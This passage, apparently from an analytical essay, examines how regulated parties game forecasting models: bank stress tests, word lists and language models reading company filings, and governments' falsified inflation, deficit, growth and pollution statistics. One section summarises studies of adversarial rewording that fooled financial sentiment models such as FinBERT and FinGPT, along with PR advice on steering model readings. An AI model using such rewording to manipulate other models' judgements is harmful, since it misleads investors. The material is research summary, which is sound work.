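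If the model is secret, a bank that lends $100 million has a one-in-three chance of failing the test and loses a third of a million dollars on average. Lending $200 million is worse, so the bank lends nothing. If the regulator publishes the loss rate and it is 2%, the bank lends $200 million, and a recession would cost it $8 million, twice what its capital can absorb. If the regulator reveals only whether a bank that lent $100 million would pass, and the answer is yes, the rate could be either 2% or 4%. Lending $200 million is then too risky, so the bank lends $100 million.

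| Loss rate in the model | Secret | Fully published | Pass or fail at $100 million revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | nothing | $200 million | $100 million |
| 4% | nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
| 8% | nothing | nothing | nothing |

With the limited answer, banks make the useful loans without gaming the test. Leitner and Williams prove that the best rule within a certain class of disclosure rules has roughly this kind of cut-off. A regulator can also encourage lending by keeping the test secret and making it easier to pass. Even then, some disclosure may be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage.

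The harm from secrecy here resembles the one Ghalme and colleagues found, where qualified people lost out because they misjudged a hidden rule. It is the best theoretical reason for the Fed to disclose something. But it supports the partial disclosure the Fed practiced before 2025 at least as well as full publication, and it cannot show whether the Fed was disclosing the right amount. The theory also leaves out the danger of many banks crowding into the same asset, which would strengthen the case for withholding some information. The trade associations' legal argument would largely rule out partial disclosure, since it would require the Fed to publish everything that helps determine a binding requirement.

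### Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the model that stood still

Both sides also cite an earlier published stress test. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies, created by Congress, that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. Before the 2008 crisis, their regulator set part of their capital requirements with a stress test whose model it had published as a regulation. The test gave little warning of the losses to come, and the government took control of both companies in September 2008.

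Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, trace the failure to two decisions. The regulator left the model's equations and coefficients unchanged while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both decisions led the model to underestimate losses. Barr cites the case as a warning about what public comment may do to the Fed's models, and the Fed cites it as an example of an outdated model in its list of the drawbacks of disclosure.

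The case is strong evidence about staleness but not about gaming, because both of these errors would have occurred even if the two companies had never looked at the model. The difference is easier to see in a formula:

missing capital = (true loss rate − loss rate in the model) × amount held

As a model goes stale, the gap between its loss rate and the actual one widens, and gaming increases the amount banks hold where there is a gap. In the example above, the model's loss rate is 2 points too low. A bank that lends $100 million without knowing this has $2 million too little capital, while a bank that doubles its lending because it knows has $4 million too little. Keeping the model secret can prevent only the additional $2 million shortfall. Updating the model's loss rate to 4% removes the whole shortfall and the incentive to game the model.

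A regulator that publishes its model therefore needs to be able to change it quickly, and Barr fears that publication will make this harder. The Fed admits that the comment process will take more resources and may favour simple, familiar models over new ones. Regulators can still change a published model, as CMS did when it replaced its Medicare formula with V28. But CMS also dropped the 2027 refit after many commenters objected, which is the kind of delay Barr predicts.

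The 2026 freeze partly supports his view, because the Fed left buffers at their old levels while it waited for comments. But the freeze was a one-off pause during a change of system, so it is weak evidence about normal years. A better test will come when the Fed finds that a model underestimates some loss and has to propose a correction that raises banks' requirements.

### Two shocks, two-year averages and lower stakes

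To make the market shock harder to game, the final rules subject banks with large trading operations to two different shocks each year, and the Fed will count the one that causes the larger loss. Suppose a bank would lose $6 billion if interest rates jumped and $5 billion if they plunged, and it buys a temporary hedge that pays $4 billion if rates jump. If the test included only a jump, the hedge would cut the projected loss from $6 billion to $2 billion. With both shocks, it cuts the loss that counts only from $6 billion to $5 billion. This is much harder to game than averaging the results of several shocks, which the Fed had also considered. In this example, the hedge would have cut the average loss from $5.5 billion to $3.5 billion.

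A bank that can guess both shocks can still hedge against them, but doing so costs more and gives it more real protection. The remedy covers only trading losses, which is its main weakness. The test still applies a single recession scenario to loans, and adding a second would help less if both scenarios used the same mistaken loss rate for a given type of loan.

Averaging stress test results over two years does almost nothing to discourage gaming. A trick that lowers one year's result by 0.2 percentage points lowers the buffer by 0.1 points for two years instead of 0.2 points for one, so the bank gains about the same in total. A bank that takes on more risk also faces only half of the resulting buffer increase in the first year. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) argues that averaging reduces the volatility of capital requirements but not fragility.

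Barr would remove the reward for gaming by separating the test from the capital requirement. Regulation would set each bank's buffer directly. Most banks outside the largest, globally important group would keep the current minimum of 2.5%. Banks with a lot of trading would need a larger buffer, linked to their trading risks. In exceptional cases, the Fed could impose an individual requirement. The Fed would continue to run the test and publish each bank's results, but it could use many scenarios and change its models at any time. When Barr was vice chair, the Fed ran extra scenarios that did not affect capital requirements, including one with high inflation during a recession and another in which large financial firms outside the banking system failed. He argues that his plan would also remove the legal case for publishing the models.

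Lowering the stakes reduces the incentive to game the test rather than the means of doing so. If a forecast had no consequences, nobody would gain by manipulating its inputs, so it could give full weight to every informative one. Barr's plan would leave some stakes, because investors and supervisors would still react to the results. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, similarly wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

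A fixed buffer would make the capital requirement cruder. Under the current system, a bank that becomes riskier should eventually face a larger buffer, while a fixed buffer would stay the same unless the Fed stepped in. Barr accepts this drawback and offers the individual requirements as a partial remedy, but they would bring back the discretion that banks complained about before 2020. Banks could also still game a fixed buffer, because it is a percentage of risk-weighted assets and regulators publish the formulas for the weights. Banks would look for assets whose weights are too low for their risk. But they would have much less reason to distort the stress test, so the Fed could use it to find the risks they had taken on.

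## Company reports written for machine readers

Public companies in the United States also supply data to forecasting models that no regulator runs. Investors use software to predict stock returns, earnings and risk from companies' annual and quarterly reports, and a company that looks healthier may raise money more cheaply. Investment funds rarely reveal their models, but many have drawn on public lists of negative words. When two finance professors published a new list in 2011, companies could see which words might count against them.

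### From word counts to language models

In the oldest method, a program calculates the proportion of a report's words that are on a list of negative words, and an analyst uses past reports to estimate how that proportion relates to the stock's return over the next few days.

Analysts at first took their negative words from a Harvard dictionary compiled for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) showed that this dictionary suits company reports badly. Almost three-quarters of the words it counted as negative in US annual reports from 1994 to 2008 were ones like "liability", which in finance is just a balance-sheet item. Their own negative list was related to returns after a report came out, and they added others, such as lists of uncertain and litigious words. Anyone can still consult these lists and later additions in the University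 of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary*.

Counting words ignores context, so a sentence that dismisses concern about a delay is rated negative. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes the surrounding words into account and can rate whole sentences. Newer models can answer questions about a text. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* (2025) uses ChatGPT to estimate companies' expected investment from their earnings calls, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that adding regulatory filings generally improved language models' stock recommendations, though in one case it made them worse.

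### Counting the machines

In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used download logs from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to find out which companies had machine readers. They attributed a download to a machine if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that fetched more than 50 companies' filings in a day. Two quantitative hedge funds, Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, made the most downloads, over 500,000 each.

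Cao and colleagues call this count an upper bound on machine readership, because a program may download a report without analysing it. But the count does seem to capture fast traders, since the first trade after a filing came 7 to 12 seconds sooner when machine downloads were one standard deviation higher. As a check, the researchers also measured the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had recently advertised AI jobs.

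Companies with more machine readers produced reports that were easier for software to process, for example by clearly separating tables from text. This makes the data more usable without making the company look better than it is. Dropping a negative word when the bad news hasn't changed, however, is gaming.

### The 2011 list as an experiment

Cao and colleagues made three comparisons at once in about 158,500 filings. They compared reports before and after 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few, and words on the new list with Harvard words that Loughran and McDonald had left out. A general improvement in business would have made the listed words rarer regardless of who was reading. A shift to more cheerful writing among companies with many machine readers would have made the Harvard words rarer too.

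This tests the effect of publishing a model more cleanly than anything in the Medicare or stress test cases, where every insurer or bank could see the model at the same time and had much the same reason to respond. The table gives the change after 2011 per unit of machine readership, in percentage points of all words.

| | Companies in the same industry | Same company over time |
|---|---|---|
| Newly listed words | −0.062 | −0.050 |
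| Harvard words | +0.010 | +0.029 |
| Difference | −0.072 | −0.079 |

Until 2011, the difference between the two vocabularies followed parallel trends at companies with many machine readers and companies with few. The shift afterwards was small, at about 0.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of machine downloads, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the research. That is about 50 words in a report of 50,000.

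In the comparison of each company with itself, more than a third of the difference comes from a rise in Harvard words. Companies may have replaced words on the new list with Harvard synonyms that were not on it, as one would expect if they were gaming the list, but then the Harvard words are not an unaffected control group. Companies also had less reason to avoid Harvard words once investors, who had used that public list for years, moved to the new one. The fall in words on the new list alone is therefore a safer measure of how far companies avoided them.

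### Other explanations

Better business could still explain part of the result. The listed words whose use fell most after 2011 include "restructuring", "termination", "restatement" and "declined", and companies recovering from the financial crisis had fewer such events to report. Comparison with the Harvard words cannot correct for this, because Loughran and McDonald left most of those words off their list for not signalling bad news in finance. If companies with many machine readers recovered faster than others, they would have used fewer listed words without trying to avoid them.

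Companies with more machine readers also cut back on Loughran and McDonald's uncertain and litigious words, on hedges such as "possibly", and on emphatic words such as "always" and "must". These changes are harder to explain by a good year, which gives companies no obvious reason to use "must" less often. However, the comparisons did not use unlisted words as a control, so a general change in drafting style could have caused the declines.

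The published version of the study, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), adds evidence about motive. The response was stronger at companies that needed outside finance, which gain more from looking healthy, and at companies with a low risk of lawsuits, which could play down bad news more safely.

The 2011 publication date is an imprecise cutoff, because Loughran and McDonald posted a draft online in 2009 and quantitative funds could well have read it then. If companies responded to the draft, the before-and-after comparison understates the effect. But the parallel trends suggest that companies did not respond before 2011. Either they noticed the list only when it appeared in a leading journal, or something else changed that year.

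Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, approached the question differently. They measured how negative each listed word still was from the words that appeared around it:

intensity = similarity to the negative group − similarity to the positive group

A negative word gets a high intensity score if it appears in contexts like those of other negative words, and a low score if its contexts are more like those of positive words. Between 1997 and 2018, the negative words in annual reports lost intensity compared with the same words in financial news and in executives' answers on earnings calls. Positive words showed no such difference. Executives have months to polish an annual report but little time to prepare an answer, so the pattern is consistent with deliberate wording.

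It does not show that the list caused the change, though. Zheng and colleagues found lower intensity after 2011, but also after 2002, when a new law required companies to disclose more about their risks and internal weaknesses. Their test compares average intensity before and after a given year without allowing for a trend, so a steady decline over two decades would produce a drop at either date.

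They also found that the share of listed negative words in the text was 85% higher in 2018 than in 1997, probably because companies feared lawsuits and added warnings. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues, who compare companies with each other, because companies with many machine readers could have added fewer such words than the rest. But the share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words doubled over the same period, which suggests that companies may soften bad news more by surrounding it with good news than by leaving out negative words.

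Publication of the list probably changed how some companies wrote, although how much of the measured shift it caused is uncertain. A second test, using filings from 2016 to 2019, found that after BERT was released, companies whose investors had more AI capability cut the proportion of sentences that BERT rated as negative. This evidence is weaker because it covers little more than a year after the release and has no equivalent of the unlisted words for comparison.

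### Executives' voices

Since about 2008, some investors have also used software that analyses how executives sound. Cao and colleagues used a free program to rate how positive and excited executives sounded in 43,462 speeches on earnings calls between 2010 and 2016. Executives sounded more positive when their companies had more machine downloads, even after the researchers allowed for the companies' results, and slightly less positive when their companies had more downloads by other readers. The link between machine downloads and how excited executives sounded was much weaker.

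These speeches all date from after investors had begun using the software, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Companies that attract quantitative investors may simply hire more polished speakers. The correlation is consistent with gaming, but it is much weaker evidence than the word counts.

More recent systems combine voice with text. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lie to me*, trained a model to detect evasive executives using 1,039 calls, 212 of them by companies that later filed a report late. Given one call from a late filer and one from a company that wasn't, the model ranks the late filer as riskier about 89% of the time. A language model that judged only the text of the questions and answers managed 55%, barely better than chance, while the length of the call alone gave 71%. A company that knew call length was predictive could change it more easily than its executives could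 learn to sound at ease under questioning.

### Whether the forecasts got worse

Companies with many machine readers avoid listed words more than others do, so two companies in equal trouble now get different counts of those words. In theory, this should make forecasts based on the counts somewhat less accurate.

The list's link with stock returns faded. Frankel, Jennings and Lee (2022), in *Disclosure Sentiment*, found that word lists explained the market's reaction to annual reports between 1996 and 2008, but not when they extended the data to 2019. Zheng and colleagues found the same with data that ended in 2018. Neither result shows that publishing the list caused the decline. The decline could have started as early as 2009, and the growing volume of legal warnings would have made word counts less informative even if nobody had gamed them. Patterns found in one set of years also often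 weaken in the next. In 2015, CFA Institute's *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* warned investors that this might happen.

A weaker reaction from investors may not mean a worse forecast. If investors realised that some companies were avoiding listed words, they would pay less attention to the count, and its link with returns would weaken. Next year's earnings are a better test, since investors' reactions do not determine them directly. Zheng and colleagues found that, over the whole period from 1997 to 2018, companies that used more listed words had lower earnings the following year. But they did not test the years after 2011 separately, so their result does not show whether the earnings forecast got worse.

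Researchers have since repaired the lists by refitting them. When Zheng and colleagues kept only the third of the negative words with the highest intensity in each year, the count was again related to returns. A count one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.16% lower over the four days from filing. *The colour of finance words* (García, Hu and Rohrer, 2022) used past price movements to classify words and two-word phrases as positive or negative, and its lists predicted new price movements better than Loughran and McDonald's. Frankel, Jennings and Lee also got better results from machine learning than from fixed lists.

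Investors therefore had ways to adjust, but funds' secrecy makes it hard to know how many did. Companies can also learn to game each adjustment. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) reports that among companies with the best earnings surprises, the average return on announcement day was 4.38% for those whose executives used the least passive language and 2.74% for those whose executives used the most. A speechwriter can turn passive sentences into active ones in minutes, so this pattern may not last if investors start trading on it.

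### Rewording for language models

Language models are harder to fool than word lists, but the advantage has shrunk as tools for rewriting text have improved. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to reword sentences that people had labelled negative in a well-known database of financial text. The new versions fooled word lists almost 99% of the time, while context-based models such as BERT held up well.

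The next attempt, Leippold and Can Turetken's *Battle of Transformers* (2024), used a stronger rewriter, GPT-4o, to attack financial language models whose inner workings the attacker could see. tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, reports that rewording cut the accuracy of FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, from 97.2% to 71.0%, and that of FinGPT, a newer model, from 99.2% to 78.5%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*, report that their attack on such models succeeded 93.4% of the time.

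These figures overstate what a company would gain. One of the successful attacks made a model rate a rise in profit as neutral instead of positive, which would work against the company. The tests also use single sentences, whereas a company would have to change how a model rates a long report as a whole. FinBERT is small and old compared with the models investors can use in 2026, so they may not share its weaknesses.

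Larger models may have other weaknesses. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, found that GPT consistently focused on certain parts of an earnings release, but that this focus did not always make its forecasts more accurate. A company could learn which parts those are and put its good news there. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) warns that a model can find a footnote perfectly when asked about it and still leave it out of its judgement. If so, a company could fully disclose bad news in a footnote without it affecting the forecast.

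A company can also test its drafts. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) uses language models to write alternative versions of earnings calls and estimate how each would change analysts' expectations, and notes that executives could test different framings the same way. Public relations firms already sell advice on writing for these models. Everything-PR's *How ChatGPT Interprets Earnings Transcripts* tells companies to write the line they want the model to repeat, then reuse it in the press release, the script and the filing. This repetition could make reading several sources a weaker safeguard, because the company wrote all of them.

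There is little evidence that companies do this or that it works. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor relations staff used AI in their work, and an estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5% of new disclosure text in 2024. But companies can use AI to write a report without tailoring it to AI readers, and neither figure comes with a comparison like the one the 2011 list made possible.

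The closest evidence is a thesis, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (2025), which finds text that resembles AI writing in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, but not in their answers to questions. This text was more positive and less uncertain than the rest, and its tone was less closely related to stock returns. Investors may have discounted it, or it may have contained less news, since it was more common at smaller and younger companies. Either way, a forecaster worried about polished text can give more weight to the answers, which executives have to come up with on the spot.

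## Official economic statistics that feed forecasts

Governments supply forecasters with figures about their own performance. Statistics offices publish inflation, growth and the budget deficit. Central banks, investors and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) use these figures to forecast next year's inflation, future growth or the chance that a government will default on its debts. A very simple model of inflation might be

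next year's inflation = a + b × this year's inflation + c × this year's wage growth

with a, b and c estimated from past data. If b is positive, a statistics office that understates this year's inflation also lowers the forecast for next year.

Unlike loan applicants and insurers, a government that controls its statistics office can change a model's inputs, the historical data used to fit it and the results used to judge it. CMS eventually finds out what a Medicare patient's care cost, but an economist who forecasts inflation usually checks the forecast against a figure from the same office that supplied the model's data.

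Governments have various reasons to misreport their statistics. Understating inflation reduces what they owe on bonds linked to consumer prices. Countries that wanted to adopt the euro had a reason to understate their deficits, because one of the tests was a deficit of no more than 3% of GDP. Some aid goes only to countries below a certain income, so a poor country has less reason to exaggerate its growth while it still qualifies. In China, the central government rewarded local governments for meeting pollution targets, and the local governments reported their own progress, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020).

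Elected governments may gain votes by overstating growth. The economist Chan and co-authors compared official growth in democracies with the growth of night-time light seen by satellites, and found that an overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in support for the incumbent. But real growth that satellites miss would also please voters, so the finding does not prove that the governments lied.

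### When a false figure spoils the forecast

Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year. One government always overstates GDP by 10%. Another reports it accurately at first, then overstates it by one more percentage point each year.

| | True GDP | Always 10% too high | Exaggeration grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100.0 | 110.0 | 100.0 |
| Year 2 | 102.0 | 112.2 | 103.0 |
| Year 3 | 104.0 | 114.4 | 106.1 |
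| Year 4 | 106.1 | 116.7 | 109.3 |
| Yearly growth | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

If a government overstates GDP by the same percentage every year, growth forecasts are unaffected, but anything that depends on the level of GDP, such as debt as a share of GDP, is distorted. If the overstatement grows each year, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 3%, forecasters will expect 3%, and next year's official figure will match their forecast if the government keeps increasing the overstatement at the same pace. If the overstatement stops growing, official growth drops to 2% and forecasters see a slowdown that isn't happening. If the government corrects an accumulated error of about 3% all at once, official GDP falls by 1%, which looks like a recession.

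A model can also learn a false relationship from such data. Suppose prices rise by 0.8% for every 1% rise in wages, but the statistics office reports only 40% of true inflation. When wages rise by 25%, prices rise by 20% and the official figure is 8%. A model fitted to many such years will learn a coefficient of 0.32 instead of 0.8. Once the office starts reporting inflation accurately, the model will still forecast 8% when wages rise by 25%, even if the wage data are accurate. Retraining will correct the coefficient only slowly while most of the past inflation figures are false.

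A machine-learning model fitted to the same numbers would make the same mistake, because nothing in the data shows that they are false. A language model's training data may also include news reports that dispute the figures, but there is little published evidence on whether this improves its forecasts.

### Argentina's consumer prices

Inflation became politically sensitive in Argentina in 2006, when it exceeded 12%. In January 2007, the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Many people suspected that official inflation figures were false from then on, and Cavallo (2013) tested that suspicion in *Online and Official Price Indexes*.

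Some gaming may have begun earlier. Lecture slides by Cavallo (2021), *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, record attempts by the government to identify the retailers in INDEC's sample. A government that knows which shops are in the sample can press only those shops to hold down prices.

From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo used software to record the daily price of every product on the websites of large supermarkets in five Latin American countries. He took the geometric mean of the price changes within each category, such as milk, and in most countries combined the categories using the government's weights. He compared the result with official figures for the same kinds of goods.

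In Argentina, annual inflation averaged 20.14% when measured from online prices, but 8.38% in official statistics. Over three and a half years, the online price index more than doubled while the official one rose by 35%. The two measures were close in Chile, where online inflation averaged 3.00% and official inflation 3.19%. They were also close in Venezuela, at 27.43% and 29.38%, even though inflation there was higher than in Argentina.

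To test for innocent explanations, Cavallo repeated the calculation with a second Argentine supermarket, with only the products under price controls, and with a basket of 45 foods that matched the one INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. The gap remained each time. The price of the food basket rose by 91% online and 31% in the official data. The four other countries are the best evidence, because they make it hard to attribute the gap to his method.

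An index built from one third of each day's online inflation closely matched the official index, so official inflation still rose and fell at about the right times. Cavallo infers that officials probably changed the final totals, which only a handful of people see, instead of thousands of individual prices. A forecaster who had worked out the ratio could have multiplied the official rate by three, just as the designer in the worked example can subtract a shift that is the same for everyone. That correction would have failed in March 2008, when a farmers' strike caused food shortages and a jump in online food prices but had no visible effect on the official food basket.

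The false inflation rate also distorted other statistics. Cavallo used online prices to estimate that 25.9% of the population was poor in early 2011, compared with 9.9% officially. He also calculated that the economy had grown by 0.5% in the year to March 2011, not the official 10%. The growth figure is rough because he applied supermarket prices to the whole economy.

The GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the economy, normally moves with consumer prices. From 2007 it rose noticeably faster than the official consumer price index but more slowly than online prices. Cavallo suggests that the government lost little by letting the deflator rise, because the media and public rarely follow it. This fits Campbell's law, since the distortion was greatest in the figure that people watched.

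Understating inflation saved Argentina's government money on inflation-linked bonds, and by budgeting for low inflation it could avoid sharing extra tax revenue with the provinces. But Cavallo thinks it more likely that officials were hiding a rise they expected to be temporary and then found it increasingly hard to admit the truth. The financial motives also conflicted, because understating inflation makes real growth look higher, and Argentina had issued securities that paid out when growth was high.

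In February 2011, the government threatened economists who published their own inflation estimates with large fines and jail, and most of them stopped. Cavallo's software ran abroad and collected prices online, so officials couldn't interfere with it directly. His website Inflación Verdadera published an index for Argentina until February 2018, more than two years after the end of what he calls in his slides the period of deception. But a government that knows which supermarket is the benchmark can still pressure that supermarket, as it could the shops in INDEC's sample.

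### Greece's deficit and the dispute over its correction

Greece joined the euro in 2001 after reporting a deficit below the 3% limit for 1999, the year on which the other members had judged it. In 2004 it revised that deficit to 3.4%. Much larger revisions followed for 2009:

| Date of estimate | Greek deficit for 2009, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (planned) | 3.7 |
| October 2009, after an election | 12.5 |
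| April 2010 | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | 15.4 |

Only part of this was gaming. The first figure was a plan, and a deep recession and weak tax collection widened the deficit during the year. But in a January 2010 report, the European Commission said political pressure on the statisticians was to blame, as well as poor methods.

Investors who want to estimate the risk of default need the deficit because it determines how fast debt grows:

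next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio ÷ (1 + growth of GDP in money terms) + deficit

If debt is 100% of GDP and GDP grows by 3% in money terms, a deficit of 3.7% of GDP leaves debt at about 101% of GDP, while a deficit of 15.4% raises it to about 112%. The same formula can be used to partly check the reported deficit, because a government that hides a deficit must still borrow the money, and its lenders have records of the loans. If debt keeps rising faster than the reported deficits can explain, the government may be understating them, although it may also be borrowing for other reasons, such as to buy shares in a bank.

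Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over the Greek statistics office in August 2010 and produced the November figure. Critics, including a member of the office's own board, accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsher austerity. They objected in particular that he counted some loss-making public companies as part of the government. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, accepted his figures.

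The timing is strong evidence against the critics. By the time Georgiou arrived, the estimate had already reached 13.6% and Greece had received its first rescue loan, so his revision accounts for less than two of the roughly twelve percentage points by which the estimate rose in total. People can reasonably disagree about whether a particular company belongs in the government accounts, but that question cannot explain the crisis.

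After years of proceedings, Greek courts cleared Georgiou of falsifying the deficit. But in 2017 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for breach of duty because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had denied him a fair hearing in that case. Prosecutions like this can damage later statistics, because statisticians learn from them that correcting a flattering figure is riskier than leaving it alone.

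### Growth seen from space

Few countries have an independent price index like Cavallo's, but satellites have recorded night-time light almost everywhere since the early 1990s. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, proposed using this light data to improve official growth figures. For countries with poor statistics, they recommended giving roughly equal weight to official growth and to growth predicted from light.

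Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used light to look for false reporting. In simplified form, he estimated

log GDP = country effect + year effect + β × log light + δ × autocracy × log light

Here β is the percentage rise in reported GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light in a democracy, and δ is the extra rise in an autocracy. If all governments reported honestly and light tracked their economies equally well, δ would be zero. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, Martinez used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measured autocracy with ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties.

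Luis Martínez found that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. The exaggeration accumulates, and after 20 years at those rates official GDP would be about 15% too high.

The difference in δ could have other causes, so the pattern of the exaggeration matters more than its average size. Martinez reported in an April 2018 draft that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country had lost its eligibility for foreign aid. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that autocracies do not inflate their trade figures, which other countries can check against their own. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which nobody outside the government can verify. These patterns are systematic evidence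 that governments distort a figure more when they have more to gain and less chance of being caught, whereas Campbell supported his law mostly with anecdotes.

### How good a yardstick light is

The satellites miss a lot of economic activity. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that they now pass over at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, long after most shopping and eating out has ended. They also need strong light. In one experiment, they detected a bank of 1,000-watt lamps in the wilderness on only half of the nights. Changes in GDP are linked mostly to the size of the lit area and much less to its brightness, so the satellites pick up a new suburb but probably miss a restaurant that stays open later.

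Light is therefore a much better guide to which places are rich than to how fast they are growing. Gibson and colleagues also found that Henderson and colleagues had attributed to light some of the variation in GDP that the calendar year explains. Without the calendar year's contribution, their model explains 21% of changes in GDP within countries, down from 77%.

This kind of noise makes it unwise to accuse a single country based on a single year. But the noise should largely average out across 184 countries, unless the errors differ systematically between autocracies and democracies. They might, because the link between light and GDP varies with a country's stage of development. In China, the link is much stronger in big cities than elsewhere. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP has grown.

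Martinez adjusted for urbanisation, electrification and economic structure, and his data end before most of the American decline that Gibson and colleagues studied. Gibson and colleagues did not test his findings, and their estimates for China rely on official GDP figures, whose accuracy is part of the dispute. Differences in development could still account for some of the 35%, but they do not easily explain why countries inflate government consumption but not trade.

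Another weakness is the quality of the older satellite data that Martinez used. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson found that these data were not a suitable proxy for GDP outside Indonesia's cities. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) have since corrected the series for known faults and extended it to 2023, and their version better predicts local development in poor countries. Repeating Martinez's comparison using the corrected series would be a useful test.

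Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night-time light to decide how much weight to give various indicators of the Chinese economy, and their results are consistent with growth above the official rate. An earlier summary by Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017), *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated*, reports that their estimate had not been appreciably below the official rate at any time since 2012. These findings don't contradict an average across all autocracies over an earlier period, but they are a reason not to simply divide a particular country's growth by 1.35.

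Martinez's 35% average treats democracies as the honest baseline. If Chan and co-authors are right that democracies exaggerate too, 35% is only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do, and autocracies' total exaggeration is higher.

### Doing Business: reforms aimed at an index

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ran from 2003 to 2021, rated about 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Its formula was published, so governments could target it. Investors treated the index as a guide to a country's prospects, though it was not a forecast, and an American aid agency used one component to help decide which countries qualified for grants.

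The Bank scored each item by its distance from the worst and best results:

score = 100 × (worst − actual) ÷ (worst − best)

In the last editions, the worst time for registering a company was 100 days and the best was half a day. A country that cut the time from 30 days to 5 would raise its score for registration time from 70 to 95. Registration time made up a quarter of the topic "starting a business", which was one of ten topics, so a minister could calculate before drafting the law that the country's overall score would rise by 0.6 points.

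Governments openly competed to rise in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In 2012, President Putin ordered Russia's government to raise the country from around 120th place to 20th by 2018. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Bank hoped countries would rise by making improvements such as faster company registration for everyone. But the index described the rules for an imaginary standard company, usually in a country's largest business city, so a government could game it by speeding up paperwork only for that kind of company in that city.

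Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the legally required times were a poor guide to the times firms reported. A reform on paper could therefore raise a score without changing much in practice, although their comparison does not show how many reforms did this.

The World Bank abandoned its Doing Business index in September 2021 over data altered by its own staff. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, released the same day, found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management. China ranked 78th when it should have ranked 85th. The investigation also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when China's data was altered and was leading the IMF by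 2021, denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's board kept her in office.

Hiding the Doing Business formula would have made it harder for governments to design reforms to raise their scores, but it would not have stopped World Bank managers from altering the data. It might have helped them, because outsiders could not have recalculated the scores. Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business and first appeared in 2024, surveys firms as well as experts, so a law that changes nothing in practice should raise a country's scores less.

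### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Changing who records the data can greatly change the reported figures. Chinese local governments reported their own air pollution until the central government introduced automatic monitoring city by city. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, just before and just after each change. Automating a monitor does not itself change air pollution, so any jump in the readings at that point probably comes from the reporting.

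Across 654 such comparisons, reported pollution rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, and 33 of the increases were statistically significant, so the underreporting was not confined to a few places.

The working-paper version by Greenstone and colleagues found that poorer cities had underreported pollution more, as had cities with dirtier air, where officials had the most reason to hide it. The new instruments might give higher readings than the old methods, but a fault in the instruments would probably raise readings by a similar proportion everywhere, which would not explain these differences between cities.

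A pollution forecast fitted to the old readings would have been too low even if the model was otherwise perfect. The false readings probably harmed residents too. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests people had been buying too little protection because they did not know how bad the air was.

Automation does not remove the motive to cheat. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into automatic monitors to lower the readings. Tampering with a monitor is riskier than changing a number in a report, because it leaves physical evidence and someone has to visit each one.

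### People who mislead health authorities

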